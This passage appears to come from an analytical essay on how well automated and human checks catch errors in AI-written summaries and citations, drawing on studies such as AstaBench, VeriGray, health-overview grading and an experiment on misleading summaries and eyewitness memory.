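Sometimes a checker sees very little of the source. *AstaBench* (2025), a set of tests for AI research agents, includes a prompt for judging citations. Under this prompt, a judge that has only a reference's title should count the reference as supporting the claim if the paper is probably relevant, going by its title. A pass then shows only that the paper seems to be on the right topic, so the 12-week trial of drug X would pass for almost any claim about drug X and asthma.

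An abstract is much better than a title, but it may be worded more confidently than the rest of the paper. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, used the LLM GPT-OSS 120B to identify the main result of 14,149 articles from their full text and rate from 1 to 10 how strongly it was stated in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion. The articles came from eight journals. In six of them, which covered subjects such as healthcare, chemistry and electronics, the discussion had the lowest average rating. In the humanities and social science journals, the ratings were similar across sections.

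This suggests that a claim can match the confidence of an abstract and still overstate the paper. Researchers usually explain a study's weaknesses and other possible causes of its results in the discussion section. If the abstract of the asthma trial reported only that drug X reduced night-time symptoms, a checker would need the full paper to learn that patients reported their own symptoms or that lung function hadn't changed.

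But the evidence for this is indirect. All the articles came from one publisher, MDPI, and one model gave all the ratings. It rated the three sections in a single response, so the ratings may partly reflect general expectations about how abstracts and discussions differ. Thelwall didn't compare the ratings with human ones because the study was about how LLMs interpret certainty. That is reasonable for predicting what a chatbot might tell its users, but the ratings don't show which section best reflects the evidence. Thelwall also didn't test whether summaries written from abstracts were more confident than summaries written from full papers.

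Using the full text also has a drawback, since long sources are harder to check, as the annotators' mistakes on TRIVIA+ suggest. A practical compromise is to give the checker the passages closest to the claim and the paper's stated limitations, and to keep the full text for disputed cases.

### Passing only the clearest sentences

A checker can pass only the claims it is surest about and refer the rest to people. Ding and colleagues tried this on VeriGray by passing only the sentences that GPT-5 labelled "explicitly supported".

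The table compares that strict setting with the ordinary one, which also passes sentences labelled "implicitly supported". The figures for the ordinary setting follow from the published detection rate and precision.

| Labels that pass | Sentences left for people | Unfaithful among passed sentences | Unfaithful sentences that reach a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicitly and implicitly supported | About 16% | About 5.6% | 72% |
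| Explicitly supported only | Under 40% | Under 4% | Roughly 85% or more |

The stricter setting sends many more of the errors to a person, but it may more than double the number of sentences people have to read. Many of the extra sentences are correct inferences, such as "more than 200 people took part" in the asthma trial. At four minutes per sentence, the average in *Verifying the Verifiers*, one person would need about 27 hours to read 400 of every 1,000 sentences, compared with about 11 hours for 160.

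The 4% figure also comes from favourable conditions, because GPT-5 had the web pages the annotators used and the comparison leaves out sentences that need outside knowledge. More of the passed sentences would count as errors under a standard that rejects true additions. About 17% of the sentences in this comparison were unfaithful, so the 4% figure wouldn't apply to a research agent that gets most of its citations wrong.

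A publisher can estimate the error rate among its passed claims by having people check a random sample of them. If they check 100 and find five errors, the true rate is probably between about 2% and 11%. Without a sample, nobody learns about the errors that passed, because people see only the claims that were flagged.

### Were supported answers more accurate?

A claim can pass every source check and still be false if the source is wrong. To test how closely support is related to accuracy in the health overviews, Agnoli and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to grade each overview against the physicians' criteria, then compared the grades with the share of statements that HallOumi had classified as supported.

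The source check results had almost no relationship to the grades for accuracy and completeness, with a rank correlation of 0.01. Overviews without any citations earned 40.4% of the available points, and those with citations earned 39.2%. This may be because Gemini wrote many of the answers from stored knowledge and found sources afterwards, but the study couldn't test this. HallOumi's mistakes would also have weakened any real relationship. The grades reflect omissions as well as errors, but the correlation was no stronger for accuracy alone. For these questions, a patient couldn't have used the source check to pick out the more accurate answers.

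The grading also shows that a judge can miss mistakes under a general criterion but find them when a criterion describes what to look for. GPT-4.1 passed 93.4% of the overviews it graded on a general criterion that required them to contain no incorrect information. For other criteria, physicians had named a particular mistake, such as advice to test a patient's blood every two weeks when a drug could become toxic within days. When GPT-4.1 graded on these criteria, it found a mistake of this kind in 28% of the overviews that it had passed on the general one.

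### Can people catch what the checker misses?

Many organisations rely on a person to review what an AI system writes. A reviewer who attended the meeting or witnessed the event being summarised may check the summary from memory. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) tested how a misleading summary affects that memory.

The participants watched a short animation in which a red car turns at a junction and hits a pedestrian. Some saw a stop sign at the junction and others a yield sign. One or two days later they read a summary that named either the right sign or the wrong one, then took a test on the original video. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026), which draws on the universities' announcement, reports that 83.6% of those who read an accurate summary chose the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those who read a misleading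 one. Whether the researchers said that an AI or a person wrote the summary made no difference.

According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), the researchers inserted the wrong sign themselves by editing AI-written summaries, so the experiment shows the effect of a plausible error, not how often AI systems make one. There were 328 participants after attention checks and only two possible answers. If about half of them read a misleading summary, 44.8% is too close to 50% to distinguish from guessing. The experiment also can't show how many people would have remembered the sign without a summary. Some may never have noticed it and trusted what they read, in which case the summary gave them a new belief about the sign instead of changing a memory.

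The reviewer would approve the error under either explanation, so the difference doesn't matter to someone relying on the review. The result applies less to reviewers who compare a summary with the source in front of them, since the participants couldn't watch the video again. This result is a good reason to give a police officer the recording, or a doctor the original notes, before asking them to approve a summary.

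Checking each claim in a summary against the source can't detect an omission, because there is no claim to check. In another part of the study, the researchers asked ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for factual summaries of the two animations. Of the 20 summaries, 19 didn't mention that the car hit the pedestrian, although this is a small sample of unusual videos. To find such an omission, a reviewer has to list the main events in the source and then look for them in the summary.
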